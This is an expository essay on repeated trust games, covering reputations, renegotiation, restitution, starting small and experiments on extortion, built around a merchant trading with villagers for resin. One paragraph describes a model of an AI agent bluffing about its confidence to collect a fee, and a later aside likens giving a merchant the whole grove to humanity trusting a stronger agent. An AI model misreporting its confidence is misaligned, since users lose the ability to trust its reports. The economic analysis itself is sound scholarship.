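Pei also worked out how often each outcome occurs when the long-run player does about as well as he can. If the villagers think a third type is possible, with a cost above 0.4, then a merchant with a θ of 0.4 pays in about 23 per cent of seasons, cheats in 69 per cent and finds no customer in 8 per cent, with earlier seasons weighted more heavily. The villagers who meet him average 3 × 0.23 − 0.69, which is zero. These are the best equilibria for the merchant, and even in them he has to pay some villagers to keep them trading. In other equilibria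 he gets much less.

### Reputations that fade

So far, the villagers could see exactly what the merchant did. Suppose instead that he pays through a courier who sometimes loses the money, so a missing payment does not prove that he cheated.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied long-run players whose partners see only noisy signs of their behaviour. In their example, the long-run player gets 2 by behaving well towards people who trust it, 3 by exploiting them, and 1 when nobody trusts it and it behaves badly. Suppose a good sign appears 90 per cent of the time after good behaviour and 30 per cent of the time after bad. If everyone knows the long-run player's type, their formula gives a patient player a maximum payoff of about 1.83. If there is a small chance that it is a commitment type, a sufficiently patient player gets nearly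 2 in every equilibrium, so even its worst equilibrium is better for it than the best one when its type is known.

But the reputation behind this payoff does not last. Cripps and colleagues proved that the short-run players almost surely learn eventually that an ordinary long-run player is ordinary, unless the behaviour it imitates would be an equilibrium anyway. After many years of good payments, one missing payment hardly changes what the villagers think of the merchant, so he can keep the money once and blame the courier. He does this repeatedly, and the missing payments slowly add up until the villagers know he is an ordinary player.

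Under perfect observation he could keep his reputation forever, because a single theft would expose him. With noise, each small theft does his reputation almost no harm, so he keeps stealing and eventually loses it. He can still earn a high average payoff because he discounts the future, which makes the average depend mainly on the early seasons. The villagers who arrive late bear much of the loss. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, there are equilibria where an ordinary long-run player and its partners very probably end up in the untrusting one-round outcome for good.

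Reputations can last longer if something renews the uncertainty about the long-run player's type. Wolitzky describes a model in which that type occasionally changes, as when a merchant hands the business to his son. Even a small chance of such a change keeps reputation valuable, because the villagers can never be certain which type of merchant they are dealing with.

Short memories can renew it too, but with a worse result for the villagers. Wolitzky also describes a model in which short-run players see only a limited number of past rounds and choose how far to trust. Their trust grows with the time since the last abuse. Once all the rounds they can see are free of abuse, the long-run player exploits them and then starts building trust again. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) has a related pattern without any hidden types. Trust is a level that both players can see, and one player invests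 in raising it only while it is below a threshold, because further investment is not worthwhile above it.

### When concern for reputation drives customers away

A long-run player may behave worse because he cares about his reputation. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in *Bad Reputation* (2003), using the example of a car mechanic who serves a succession of motorists. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair. The motorists fear that he may be a dishonest one who replaces every engine. They can see which repairs he did for earlier customers, but not which repairs those customers needed.

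Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one is worth −2. An honest mechanic who has replaced several worn-out engines begins to look dishonest. If one more replacement would end his business, he has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. But a mechanic who gives every car a tune-up is right only half the time, so a motorist who hires him can expect ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. Motorists understand this and stay away, which leaves him no way to prove he is honest. He therefore starts to worry about his reputation even earlier, when one more replacement would bring him to the point where nobody hires him. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so a very patient mechanic gets almost nothing from a trade that would have benefited everyone.

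The motorists' power to walk away causes the damage here. They lose nothing by walking away, and they do so even from an honest mechanic whom they would like to hire. In later work with Fudenberg and Levine, Ely found the same problem in a broad class of games in which short-run players can opt out, though not for every set of possible types. The problem doesn't arise in the resin trade because paying is always the right thing for the merchant to do, and villagers can see whether he pays. The danger is greater where the stronger side knows things the weaker side cannot check, since good and bad conduct may then look alike.

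*The Confidence Game* (2026) applies a reputation model to an AI agent whose user cannot directly tell an easy task from a hard one. The agent reports its confidence, and the user either delegates the task or rejects the agent. Rejecting gives her r − e, while delegating gives her r times the success rate she expects, minus c. She therefore delegates when she expects a success rate of at least 1 − (e − c)/r, a threshold like the villager's 1/4. An agent with a hard task can bluff and collect its fee now, but it risks the reputation that keeps it employed later. The model has two periods, and the second represents the rest of a longer relationship.

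### A weaker side that also lasts

Wolitzky explains why the merchant can find it harder to build a reputation with one villager who returns every season than with a succession of short-run villagers. In the version where everyone can see the payment on board, a short-run villager who expects payment this season trades, because nothing that happens later affects her. A villager who returns every season also has to consider what the merchant will do once she starts to trust him. She may suspect that he will bring payment only until she begins to trade, and then treat her as badly as he can. If she refuses to trade, years of visible payments do nothing to disprove this, because he has had no chance to mistreat her.

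Levine and Fudenberg's lower bound on the long-run player's payoff can fail when the weaker player is also patient, even if the long-run player is much more patient. One of the conditions that restore the bound is enough noise in what the players observe that any signal could follow any action. The weaker player can then learn the long-run player's whole strategy, rather than only how it has behaved so far.

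If the two sides are equally patient, even a shared interest may not be enough to secure cooperation. Wolitzky gives a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. Sufficiently patient players can end up with almost nothing in equilibrium. A villager who returns each season is harder to exploit one season at a time than a series of strangers, but she may also keep refusing a merchant who would have paid her.

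## Whether a threat to stop trading is believable

In the running game, the villager's threat to stop trading is easy to believe because she loses nothing by carrying it out. In a variant of the earlier case where the merchant also brings the village's salt, a season without trade is worth -2 to the villager instead of -4, and all other payoffs stay the same.

Even if she expects the merchant to cheat, she still hands over the resin, which gives her -1 and him 5. Doing this every season is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Losing her trust left him with nothing when there was no salt, whereas now she keeps supplying him and he does better than he would by trading honestly. He therefore gains if he can convince her that he will never pay.

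### How long a stoppage she can keep up

Threatening to stop trading forever will not deter him, because she would not carry out the threat. If she hands over the resin every season, she gets at least -1 a season whatever he does, so -1 is her minmax value. Refusing forever would give her -2 a season, and no equilibrium can give her less than her minmax value.

A short stoppage is more believable. Suppose she trades until he cheats, stays at home for one season, and then trades as before. If she supplies him during the stoppage, he takes the resin without paying, and she stays at home the following season instead. Over two seasons he gets 3 + 3δ by being honest and 5 by cheating, so the threat deters him if his δ is at least 2/3.

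For the villager, holding out means -2 this season and 3 the next. Giving in means -1 this season and -2 the next, and after that the two paths are the same. She holds out if

-2 + 3δ ≥ -1 − 2δ, that is, if δ ≥ 0.2.

A longer stoppage can deter a less patient merchant, but the villager has to be more patient to keep it up. If the stoppage lasts T seasons, her average payoff from its start is 5δᵀ − 2, which must be at least −1.

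| Length of stoppage | Lowest δ at which it deters the merchant | Lowest δ at which the villager carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| One season | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Two seasons | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Three seasons | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Permanent | 0.40 | none below 1 |

She also needs more patience if the salt matters more. If a season without it is worth -4, she needs a δ of at least 0.43 to hold out for one season.

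She refuses to trade only because the merchant would cheat her if she resumed, so this equilibrium oddly requires him to help enforce a stoppage meant to punish him. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) identifies the same feature in the usual proof of the folk theorem. If the merchant made an honest offer during the stoppage, she would want to accept it.

### Agreeing to forget the offence

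He has good reason to make that offer, because the stoppage gives her -2 and him 0 for the season, while honest trade would give each of them 3. But if he expects her to forgive him, he will cheat again, since cheating gets him 5 instead of 3 and he loses nothing later.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised this objection to repeated-game threats in general, including subgame-perfect ones. It also applies to the original running game, where staying at home leaves the villager no worse off than trading with a cheat, but 3 a season worse off than a fresh start would.

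Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a position that both players would prefer to swap for another position in the same equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Players can still respond to past cheating by moving to a position that is worse for the cheater and better for the victim, but not to one that is worse for both.

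To be believable, a punishment has to leave the victim at least as well off as the deal did. This is possible in Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players who both cooperate get 2 each, players who both cheat get 0 each, and one who cheats a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets -1. After one player cheats, he must cooperate for a while as the other player cheats. The victim then gets 3 a round instead of 2, so he has no reason to end the punishment early. The offender accepts -1 because doing so lets him return to 2 a round.

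The trust game has no outcome like this for a villager who already gets 3. She can average 3 only if the merchant pays in full every season, and then he gets 3 as well. An even deal therefore fails the test, however patient they are.

A deal that favours the merchant can pass this test. Suppose he normally pays half price, which gives her 1 a season and him 4. If he cheats, she sells him only 40 per cent of the usual quantity the next season, at full price. If payoffs shrink in proportion to the quantity, each of them gets 1.2 that season. She prefers this to the normal deal, so she will not agree to skip the punishment. In the original game without the salt, the punishment deters him if his δ is at least about 0.36. But under Farrell and Maskin's condition, such deals can give her an average of at most about 2.1 a season, and only about 1.7 if she loses 2 in a season without trade.

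Renegotiation often changes which deals are possible without ruling out cooperation. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that sufficiently patient players have an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in almost every finite two-player game. In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly stronger conditions.

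Economists also disagree about how easily players could cancel a punishment. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Geir Asheim in which either player can always insist on returning to the original plan. If a villager agreed to resume trade early, the merchant could cheat her again and she would have no claim for it, so she has a reason to refuse. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* also relies on social norms, and finds that outcomes that survive renegotiation always exist. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own concept suits more than two players, because some players might make a separate agreement. For example, a merchant facing several villages could try to settle with one of them.

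### Making the offender pay to return

The villager can keep the even deal if the merchant can compensate her. In the original game, with no salt and a δ of 0.8, cheating gains him 2. Suppose she will trade again only after he has paid her 2.5 on top of the usual price. A payment of 2.5 next season is worth 2 today, so it cancels his gain, and any larger payment makes cheating a loss.

In the season when he pays, he gets 0.5 and she gets 5.5, assuming the payment is worth as much to her as it costs him. She now wants the penalty, so he can't talk her into skipping it. He is willing to pay because she won't trade until he does, and honest trade from then on is worth 15 to him.

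A party who can only refuse to trade can therefore still collect a fine, as long as the fine is no larger than the offender's gain from resuming trade. With a discount factor of δ, the limit is 3/(1 − δ), or 15 when δ is 0.8. This is enough to deter any merchant with a δ of at least 0.4, the same threshold as for permanent refusal. Farrell and Maskin report a similar result by Eric van Damme for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be sustained at the same discount factors whether or not the players can renegotiate.

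Restitution can also support a stoppage that hurts the villager. With the salt back in the example, suppose she loses her claim to restitution if she supplies the merchant before he pays. Holding out gives her -2 this season instead of -1, but it preserves a claim worth 2 today. She therefore holds out, and the merchant no longer has to punish her for giving in.

A debt of 2.5 may still be too small if the two can renegotiate on the day he is due to pay. Suppose he arrives without the money and offers to trade honestly at once if she cancels the debt. In the original game she would accept, because by refusing she would lose 3 today and keep a claim worth only 2. The debt would have to be at least 3.75 to make waiting worthwhile, or 6.25 if she also needs the salt. He would pay either sum to restore the trade, so she should ask for more than his gain from cheating.

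Restitution also gives the villager a reason to accuse him falsely. This isn't a problem in the running game, because both of them can see whether he paid, but it would be if the dispute were over whether the salt was up to standard.

### Finding out cheaply

All of these punishments hurt the villager if she has to use them often, so she would rather avoid merchants who are going to cheat. One way to do this is to start with small trades.

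*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies a trust game in which the trusting player chooses how much to risk each round, from 0 to 1. If she risks an amount α and the other player cooperates, they each get α and the game continues. If he betrays her, he gets α times x, she loses an amount proportional to α, and the relationship ends. Only he knows x, which measures how tempting betrayal is to him.

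He can be a reliable partner if x, his gain from betrayal divided by his gain from a round of cooperation, is no more than 1/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.8, this limit is five. If x exceeds this limit, he will eventually betray her. Permanently shrinking the stakes does not change this, because it shrinks his gains from honesty and betrayal by the same proportion. Small stakes can, however, get him to betray her while she has little to lose.

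This works only if the stakes rise slowly. Suppose x is 10 and δ is 0.8. Betraying her now brings 10α. Waiting one season brings α now and then ten times next season's stake, discounted by 0.8. He prefers to betray her now only if the stake will rise by less than 12.5 per cent. At about that rate, a villager who begins with a tenth of her crop would need about 20 seasons to reach the whole of it. If she raised the stake faster, he would behave well until it was large enough to be worth stealing.

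After a few honest seasons, the weaker party thinks better of the merchant and may be tempted to move to larger trades sooner than she planned. If he expects her to speed up, he has more reason to wait before betraying her. Hua and Watson allow for this by requiring that the trusting player never wants to change her plan as she learns. They find that stakes still start small and rise gradually, and that trade is possible however likely she thinks betrayal is. *Starting Small and Commitment*, an earlier paper by Watson, gets a similar result when each side is unsure of the other. In its most efficient equilibria, unreliable partners reveal themselves quickly, though not under a strict renegotiation condition.

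Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Hua and Watson describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which people who were very unsure of their partners built trust when they could begin with low stakes.

The method works only if the villager can limit her losses by limiting the trade. If the merchant uses his first small purchase to find out where the trees are, he can take far more than she agreed to risk. The method also depends on his character staying the same, and a merchant who was honest when he had one boat may behave differently when he has ten.

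### Splitting the exchange

Even with a merchant she knows well, the villager can reduce what he gains from a single theft. She can hand over the crop in ten equal lots, rather than all at once, and ask for payment after each. If he cheats on the last lot of the season, he gains 0.2 instead of 2, and she still stops trading with him. In the original game, this lowers the δ he needs from 0.4 to about 0.06, assuming the time between lots is too short to matter. Cheating on an earlier lot is even less attractive, because he also loses the rest of that season's trade.

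If the merchant is never coming back, trade unravels backward from the last lot, just as it unravels from the last season when the number of seasons is known. Splitting the crop into lots lets a small amount of future trade support more cooperation, but some future trade is still necessary.

A similar problem arises when someone sells knowledge. In *Selling Information*, an agent can prove to a firm that she is competent, but once she has, the firm has no reason to pay for the proof. She does better by giving some evidence away and selling the rest a little at a time, though she still gets only part of its value.

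Some things can't be split. Half a bridge is not worth half as much as a whole one, and an investor often has to build the whole mine before it produces anything. Dividing goods into ten lots also gains the villager nothing if the merchant can seize the untraded lots once he has landed.

### Putting the rewards later

Another approach is to give the party who is tempted to cheat terms that improve over time. A reward due in ten seasons gives him a reason to behave in every season until he receives it, but not afterward.

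Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, found that this pattern is very general. In Ray's model, one party can walk away between rounds but always honours the current agreement, while the other can break it. If the temptation to cheat continues to limit what they can agree on, every efficient arrangement between them eventually reaches the terms best for the party who can cheat.

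Ray's examples include a lender whose borrower can keep the whole harvest and never repay. The lender is in much the same position as the villager, since her only response is to stop lending. To put numbers on it, suppose a loan of size L produces a harvest of 2√L, there is no interest, and δ is 0.4. One efficient arrangement goes as follows:

- **First season:** she lends about 0.10, the harvest is 0.64, and he hands over all of it.
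- **Every later season:** she lends 0.64, the harvest is 1.6, and he repays 0.64 and keeps 0.96.

He gives up the first harvest because the later seasons will be worth 1.6 to him when they begin. That is worth 0.64 in the first season, exactly what he would gain by defaulting then. After that he keeps 0.96 every season, which is worth 1.6 to him, the same as running off with one harvest. The lender makes a profit of about 0.54 in the first season and breaks even from then on.

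This result is unattractive for the weaker party because the stronger party stays honest only by getting nearly all the gains from trade in the long run. Bargaining power affects only how long it takes to reach that split. If the stronger party has all the bargaining power at the start, he gets his best terms at once, and the weaker party has no profitable early period.

Ray also discusses several conditions under which the pattern breaks down. If both parties are patient enough, the temptation to cheat stops mattering and the terms need not shift. If the lender can replace a borrower at no cost and nobody hears about it, she will drop him as soon as his good terms begin, so he has no reason to give up the first harvest. And if the parties bargain afresh every season, neither can count on the terms they agreed for later. Ray's arrangements pass the ordinary renegotiation test, because no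 change would benefit both sides, but one side can still demand a change that benefits only itself.

Cheats can also start again elsewhere. If a borrower can default and find a new lender who knows nothing about him, lenders cannot offer good terms from the beginning, because he would default and get the same terms from someone else. They can offer poor terms that improve as the relationship continues, since a borrower who defaults then has to start again on poor terms. A merchant who could choose among many rivers would be in the same position.

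### When one act of cheating ends the relationship

Most of these arrangements work only if the villager survives being cheated and still has something to sell. In a stoppage, the villager threatens to withhold next season's resin, and restitution is what the merchant pays to get it back. Neither is any use if the merchant burns the village as he leaves or takes the grove.

He may still have a reason not to take the grove, because honest trade is worth 15 to him at a δ of 0.8. He will leave the grove alone if taking it is worth less than that. The villager doesn't have to carry out a threat, because taking the grove ends the trade whether or not she wants it to. But this also means she cannot respond to a first offence, correct a misjudgement of his patience or ask for a larger payment next time, so her estimate of what the grove is worth to him has to be right before he acts.

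Starting small is least useful when the stakes then rise in one large jump. In Hua and Watson's model, a merchant who is going to betray her will always wait one more season if the stakes are about to rise by a factor of 1/δ or more, however tempting betrayal is. At a δ of 0.8, that is a rise of only 25 per cent. Going from trading a few jars to giving him access to the whole grove is a far larger jump, so honest and dishonest merchants will both pay for the jars. She would learn very little from years of good conduct over small sums about what he will do with the grove. The same difficulty arises in humanity's own case.

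She would have to find steps in between, such as letting him tap a few trees and then a few more. If no such steps exist, her safest course is to keep him out of the grove and go on selling him resin.

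## Laboratory experiments with partners who cannot retaliate

The models so far assume that the villager will stop trading with a merchant who cheats her, and that the merchant will foresee this. Economists and psychologists can test both assumptions by having people play such games for real money. The players are usually students at separate computers who never learn their partners' identities. An experimenter can remove one player's ability to retaliate, or announce which round will be the last, and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

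### When refusal is the only sanction

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, ran a trust game much like the resin trade. Each player starts a round with 40 cents. The first player can keep hers, which ends the round, or send it to the second player. The experimenters double what she sends, so he then has 120 cents, which he either keeps or splits evenly with her. If he keeps it all, she can respond only by not sending money in later rounds.

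The 56 subjects, in four sessions at the University of Pittsburgh, played this game repeatedly with one partner before moving on to another. In the first 20 repeated games, each pair had an 80 per cent chance of playing again after every round, so their δ was in effect 0.8. A second player who always shared could expect 300 cents from a repeated game. If he kept the money once and his partner never sent any again, he could expect 280. The formula for the merchant's threshold, (d − c)/(d − p), gives 60/80, or 0.75. Engle-Warnick and Slonim chose a δ just above this so that cooperation would be possible but difficult.

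They then searched for the smallest set of rules that would reproduce what the subjects did. A single rule was enough for the first players: send money until the partner keeps it, then never send any again. This is the villager's rule from the running game. It matched 72 per cent of the games in the half of the data they used to find it, and 67 per cent in the other half.

These figures exaggerate how often anyone carried out the threat. If a partner never cheats, a player who would have stopped sending looks the same as one who would have kept sending anyway. A rule of always sending matches about 61 per cent of the games by itself. The round-by-round data are better evidence. After a partner had kept the money even once in a game, the odds that the first player would send fell by about 98 per cent.

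So people did stop dealing with cheats, but doing so cost them nothing. A first player who stopped sending had 40 cents a round, whereas one who trusted a cheat had nothing. The first player was therefore like a villager who doesn't need the merchant's salt.

### Choosing whom to trade with again

A trader who is unhappy with one partner in a market can also switch to another. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) set up an experimental market in which people could deal with strangers or keep returning to the same partner. One side offered payment, and the other decided how much effort or quality to supply.

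When a third party enforced the contracts, traders mostly made public offers, dealt with each other once and did not care who their partner was. Without enforcement, they made most of their offers privately to particular partners, shared the gains equally and formed long relationships. They ended the relationship if a partner supplied poor quality, and the threat of losing it did a great deal to keep quality high.

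Losing a relationship hurts only if it was worth more than the alternatives. This probably explains why the equal sharing mattered. A seller who gets generous terms from one buyer has something to lose when that buyer leaves, even if there are other buyers. The villager offers similarly generous terms when she accepts half payment to make the merchant more reliable.

The successful relationships had generous terms and high quality from the beginning. This seems to conflict with the advice to start small, but pairs that began badly had probably broken up, so the surviving relationships are a biased sample. Traders may also need less caution when a bad deal costs them only one round's payment. Participants in the experiment that Hua and Watson cite, *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021), had more reason to be careful because they could not tell how trustworthy their partners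 were.

In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, a draft that followed the market experiment, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) tested whether ending a relationship loses its force when the other side can easily find a new partner. They made agents scarce, so that the people who could shirk were in demand. The agents' effort was as high as before. In the resin trade, by contrast, the merchant needs more patience to stay honest if another village will sell to him. The two results are compatible if a new partner would not immediately offer terms as generous as the old one's. A merchant who could get the same terms anywhere would still lose nothing when a village stopped selling to him.

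### Honesty when there is no future

A second player may share the money because he wants his partner to send more in later rounds, or because he thinks keeping it would be unfair. Experimenters can separate these motives by announcing which round is the last, since fairness is then the only reason to share in that round.

Engle-Warnick and Slonim's subjects finished with up to 20 games that lasted exactly five rounds. In the last round, when their partners could no longer respond, second players who received money kept it 44 per cent of the time and shared it the rest of the time. Most of these second players had probably been honest until then, since first players rarely sent money to anyone who had already cheated them. If so, somewhat under half of them had been honest for the sake of later rounds.

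Some players also anticipated the end. In the rules that best fitted the five-round games, some first players sent money for three or four rounds and then stopped, and some second players shared for two or three rounds and then kept everything. Others always sent or always shared. Among second players whose behaviour was a best reply to some first players, average earnings fell from 59.0 cents a round in the earlier games to 55.8 in the later ones. If trade had unravelled completely, they would have earned 40. Trade was therefore declining, as theory predicts, but much of it remained. The subjects had always played the open-ended games first, which may have made them more trusting in the five-round games than newcomers would have been.

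The prospect of future rounds has a similar effect in prisoner's dilemma experiments. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that might continue after any round with games of fixed length, and found significantly less opportunism in the games that might continue. In fixed-length games, experience doesn't always make cooperation end earlier. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, review two experiments with ten-round games that had different results. In Selten and Stoecker's, the first defection came earlier and earlier as the 35 players gained experience. In Andreoni and Miller's, cooperation dropped sharply at the end of each game but tended to last longer as the players gained experience.

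### When only the stronger player can replace a partner

In the trust games, the weaker player could always stop trading without loss. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) instead gave the stronger player the power to end a relationship. Their subjects were 167 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg.

In each group, one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players". Each side got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got nothing. The game lasted 60 rounds, though the players knew only that there would be many.

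In 17 groups, everyone kept the same partners throughout. In the other 29, a third single player waited without pay, and every ten rounds the double player could bring that player in to replace one of the other two. Nobody could replace the double player. A single player in a fixed group could always secure 10 cents a round by defecting, but the possibility of replacement reduced this minmax value to 0. Fair cooperation could still be an equilibrium in the groups with replacement.

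Hilbe and colleagues classed a double player as an extortioner if the double player cooperated at least 10 per cent less than the single players and the more cooperative single players earned more than the less cooperative ones. An extortioner therefore gives partners a reason to cooperate but takes most of the benefit. Only 1 of the 17 double players who could not replace partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who could.

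| Groups | Double player cooperates | Single players cooperate | Double player's cents per interaction | Single player's cents per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement (17) | 38.6% | 42.4% | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Replacement, no extortion (16) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Replacement, extortion (13) | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 | 16.1 |

The comparison between groups with and without replacement is a fair test of the effect of the power to replace, because the experimenters decided which groups had it. The comparison between extortioners and other double players is weaker evidence. Hilbe and colleagues classified double players by how they had played, so one who happened to have unusually cooperative partners was more likely to count as an extortioner.

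Extortion changed how the money was divided much more than it changed the total. An extortioner and a single player together made about 43 cents per interaction, compared with 44 in the other groups with replacement. Full cooperation would have earned them 60 cents, and the extortioner's half, 30 cents, would have been more than the 27.1 cents that extortioners averaged. But full cooperation was rare, and extortioners earned more than the other double players did.

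These figures cover only the rounds in which people played, and when double players could replace their partners, single players sat out a third of the game on average. Over the whole game, double players with this power earned about €29 and single players less than €8. Without it, double players earned about €25 and single players about €11.

A single player who defected in every round could have reduced the double player's income from that game to 10 cents a round or less. But double players replaced 51 per cent of the single players who cooperated half the time or less, and only 17 per cent of those who cooperated more. A few single players tried to resist an extortioner, and most of them soon lost their places. In questionnaires afterwards, many of those who lost their places seemed to regret having resisted.

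Single players were in the position of the villager who needs the salt, for whom refusing to trade is worse than being cheated. Replaceability seems to have made the difference, because Hilbe and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments without it soon opposed exploitation, accepting long runs of mutual defection to stop an extortioner from profiting. People gave in more readily in another experiment, where they believed they were facing an anonymous institution with a fixed strategy and so had little reason to resist.

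A public record didn't protect the single players either. After every round, everyone in the group saw all the decisions, so even the player waiting to join knew how the double player treated people. In reputation theory, a long-run player with a bad record loses future customers. But the waiting player had no other group to join and earned nothing by staying out, so an extortioner's record did not deter replacements.

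Extortioners also exploited their partners' fear of losing their places. The extortioners' cooperation rate fell from 43.8 per cent in the first five rounds of each ten-round block to 30.4 per cent in the last five, just before they decided whom to keep. Perhaps they had noticed that protesting was riskiest for single players at that point. Double players who were not extortioners showed no significant decline.

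Slightly more than half of the double players with this power did not use it to exploit anyone. They cooperated as much as their partners and earned the same payoff, although they could have taken more.

### Accepting a smaller share

People often refuse the lopsided deals that the folk theorem allows, at least when refusing is safe.

Beckenkamp and colleagues had fixed pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for 40 rounds. In one version, both players had high payoffs, with 12 points each for mutual cooperation. In another, all payoffs were a third lower, so mutual cooperation gave each player 8. In the unequal version, one player had the high payoffs and the other the low ones. Players cooperated 59 per cent of the time in the high-payoff version and 70 per cent in the low-payoff version, but only 39 per cent in the unequal version.

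Players with low payoffs did most to break up cooperation. They were more likely to defect after a round of mutual cooperation, possibly to even out the earnings. Players with high payoffs started cooperation more often and tolerated more defection. Long runs of mutual cooperation were extremely rare in the unequal pairs, even though low-payoff players would have earned 8 points a round from it and only 4 from mutual defection.

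The earlier studies that Beckenkamp and colleagues review mostly found less cooperation when payoffs were unequal. Sheposh and Gallo had 80 people play for 50 rounds and found 31 per cent cooperation with unequal payoffs and 39 per cent with equal ones. In the unequal game, the worse-paid players cooperated 25 per cent of the time and the better-paid players 37 per cent. Talley found that telling people both players' payoffs increased cooperation when the payoffs were equal and reduced it when they were not. Croson also found less cooperation with unequal payoffs, but no significant difference between the better-paid and worse-paid players.

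These people were willing to lose money rather than accept a smaller share, whereas most of Hilbe and colleagues' single players accepted one. One obvious difference among several between the games is that nobody could replace the low-payoff players. A stronger side that offers a lopsided deal may therefore meet more resistance than the folk theorem suggests, unless it can easily do without the person who resists.

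### Unequal power to punish

In another set of experiments, both sides could punish, but one could do much more damage. For *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) recruited 120 people at University College London to play two 50-round prisoner's dilemmas each. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 unit, worth 6 pence, and mutual defection gave each 0. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 3 units, while the cooperator lost 2.

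After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment cost the target 1 unit, and a strong player's cost 4. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same strength and one against a partner of the other strength. Before each round, either player could opt out, which cancelled the game and the punishment for that round.

| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner |
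|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Opted out of the round | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Cooperated, then punished a partner who defected | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| Retaliated after punishment for defecting | 0% | 21% | 24% | 0% |

Strong players cooperated with weak partners 78 per cent of the time, only 6 percentage points less than with strong partners. The 78 per cent figure probably slightly overstates how well they treated the weak, because it excludes rounds in which a player opted out, and weak players had most reason to opt out when they expected their partner to defect.

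Weak players opted out most often when they faced strong partners, in about one round in five. Opting out is the kind of withdrawal that matters to the villager, because a player who opted out could not lose anything in that round. It also denied the strong player any gain, which gave strong players some reason to behave well even towards someone who could barely hurt them.

The strong players' power to punish was less useful than expected. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them brought no further improvement. In some conditions, punishment made them more likely to defect again and to retaliate. Weak players retaliated against strong partners in 21 per cent of the cases where they could, even though a strong partner could hit back four times as hard. The percentages in the last row of the table are imprecise, however, because the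 whole experiment included only 107 opportunities for retaliation.

One possible explanation is that players had only two choices, which made it hard for punishment to produce a small improvement. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) tested this with another 120 people. Players now chose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds. For each second that both cooperated, each player received 1 unit, and whoever stopped first received a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's punishment reduced the target's payoff by 6 units, enough to cancel the bonus.

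Both weak and strong players cooperated for longer with strong partners than with weak ones, and punishment by strong players never increased cooperation. When a weak player was paired with a strong one, the two chose equally high levels of cooperation on average.

Bone and colleagues' experiments suggest that people cooperate slightly more with a partner who could hurt them. They also suggest that cooperation in these games depended mainly on whether the partner had cooperated, which weak players could do as easily as strong ones.

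### Small punishments

A weak party that can do a little harm may be no better off than one that can do none. Experiments on one-off dealings give some reason to think so, because the power to punish changes how people behave before anyone uses it.

*Carry a big stick, or no stick at all* (Calabuig, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) reports a trust game with 96 students at the University of Valencia. Each player started a round with 10 or 40 tokens. An investor sent some of her tokens to an allocator, the experimenters tripled them, and the allocator decided how many to return. In half of the rounds, the investor could then punish the allocator, destroying 3 of his tokens for each one she gave up. Pairs played a single round under each set of rules, so investors could not build a relationship.

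An investor's wealth determined how much of the allocator's money she could destroy. Suppose she sends 5 tokens and gets nothing back. If she started with 10 and the allocator with 40, she has 5 left and he has 55, and she can destroy at most 15 of his tokens, or 27 per cent. If she started with 40 and he with 10, she has 35 left and he has 25, and she can destroy all of his tokens using about 8 of her own.

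The option to punish led investors to send more only when they were richer than the allocator. Poorer investors, whose threat was weak, sent no more than those who could not punish. The option to punish generally made allocators return more, except when the investor's endowment was high, even though the investor could then do the most damage. Calabuig and colleagues conclude that fear of punishment cannot explain this pattern. They think it fits better with the idea that threats can weaken people's own willingness to be fair.

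When punishment was impossible, differences in wealth had no effect on the general level of trust or returns. Allocators did not take more from investors poorer than themselves. This is modest evidence that being better off does not by itself make people exploit those who cannot retaliate.

Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, examined why punishment backfires. In their game, an employer offered a wage and a worker then chose one of four levels of effort. Each step up in effort was worth 30 points to the employer, but the highest level cost the worker 18. The employer could spend up to 5 points on punishment, which took either the same amount or three times as much from the worker. In some sessions, the employer announced the punishment in advance, and in others the worker learned of it only after choosing.

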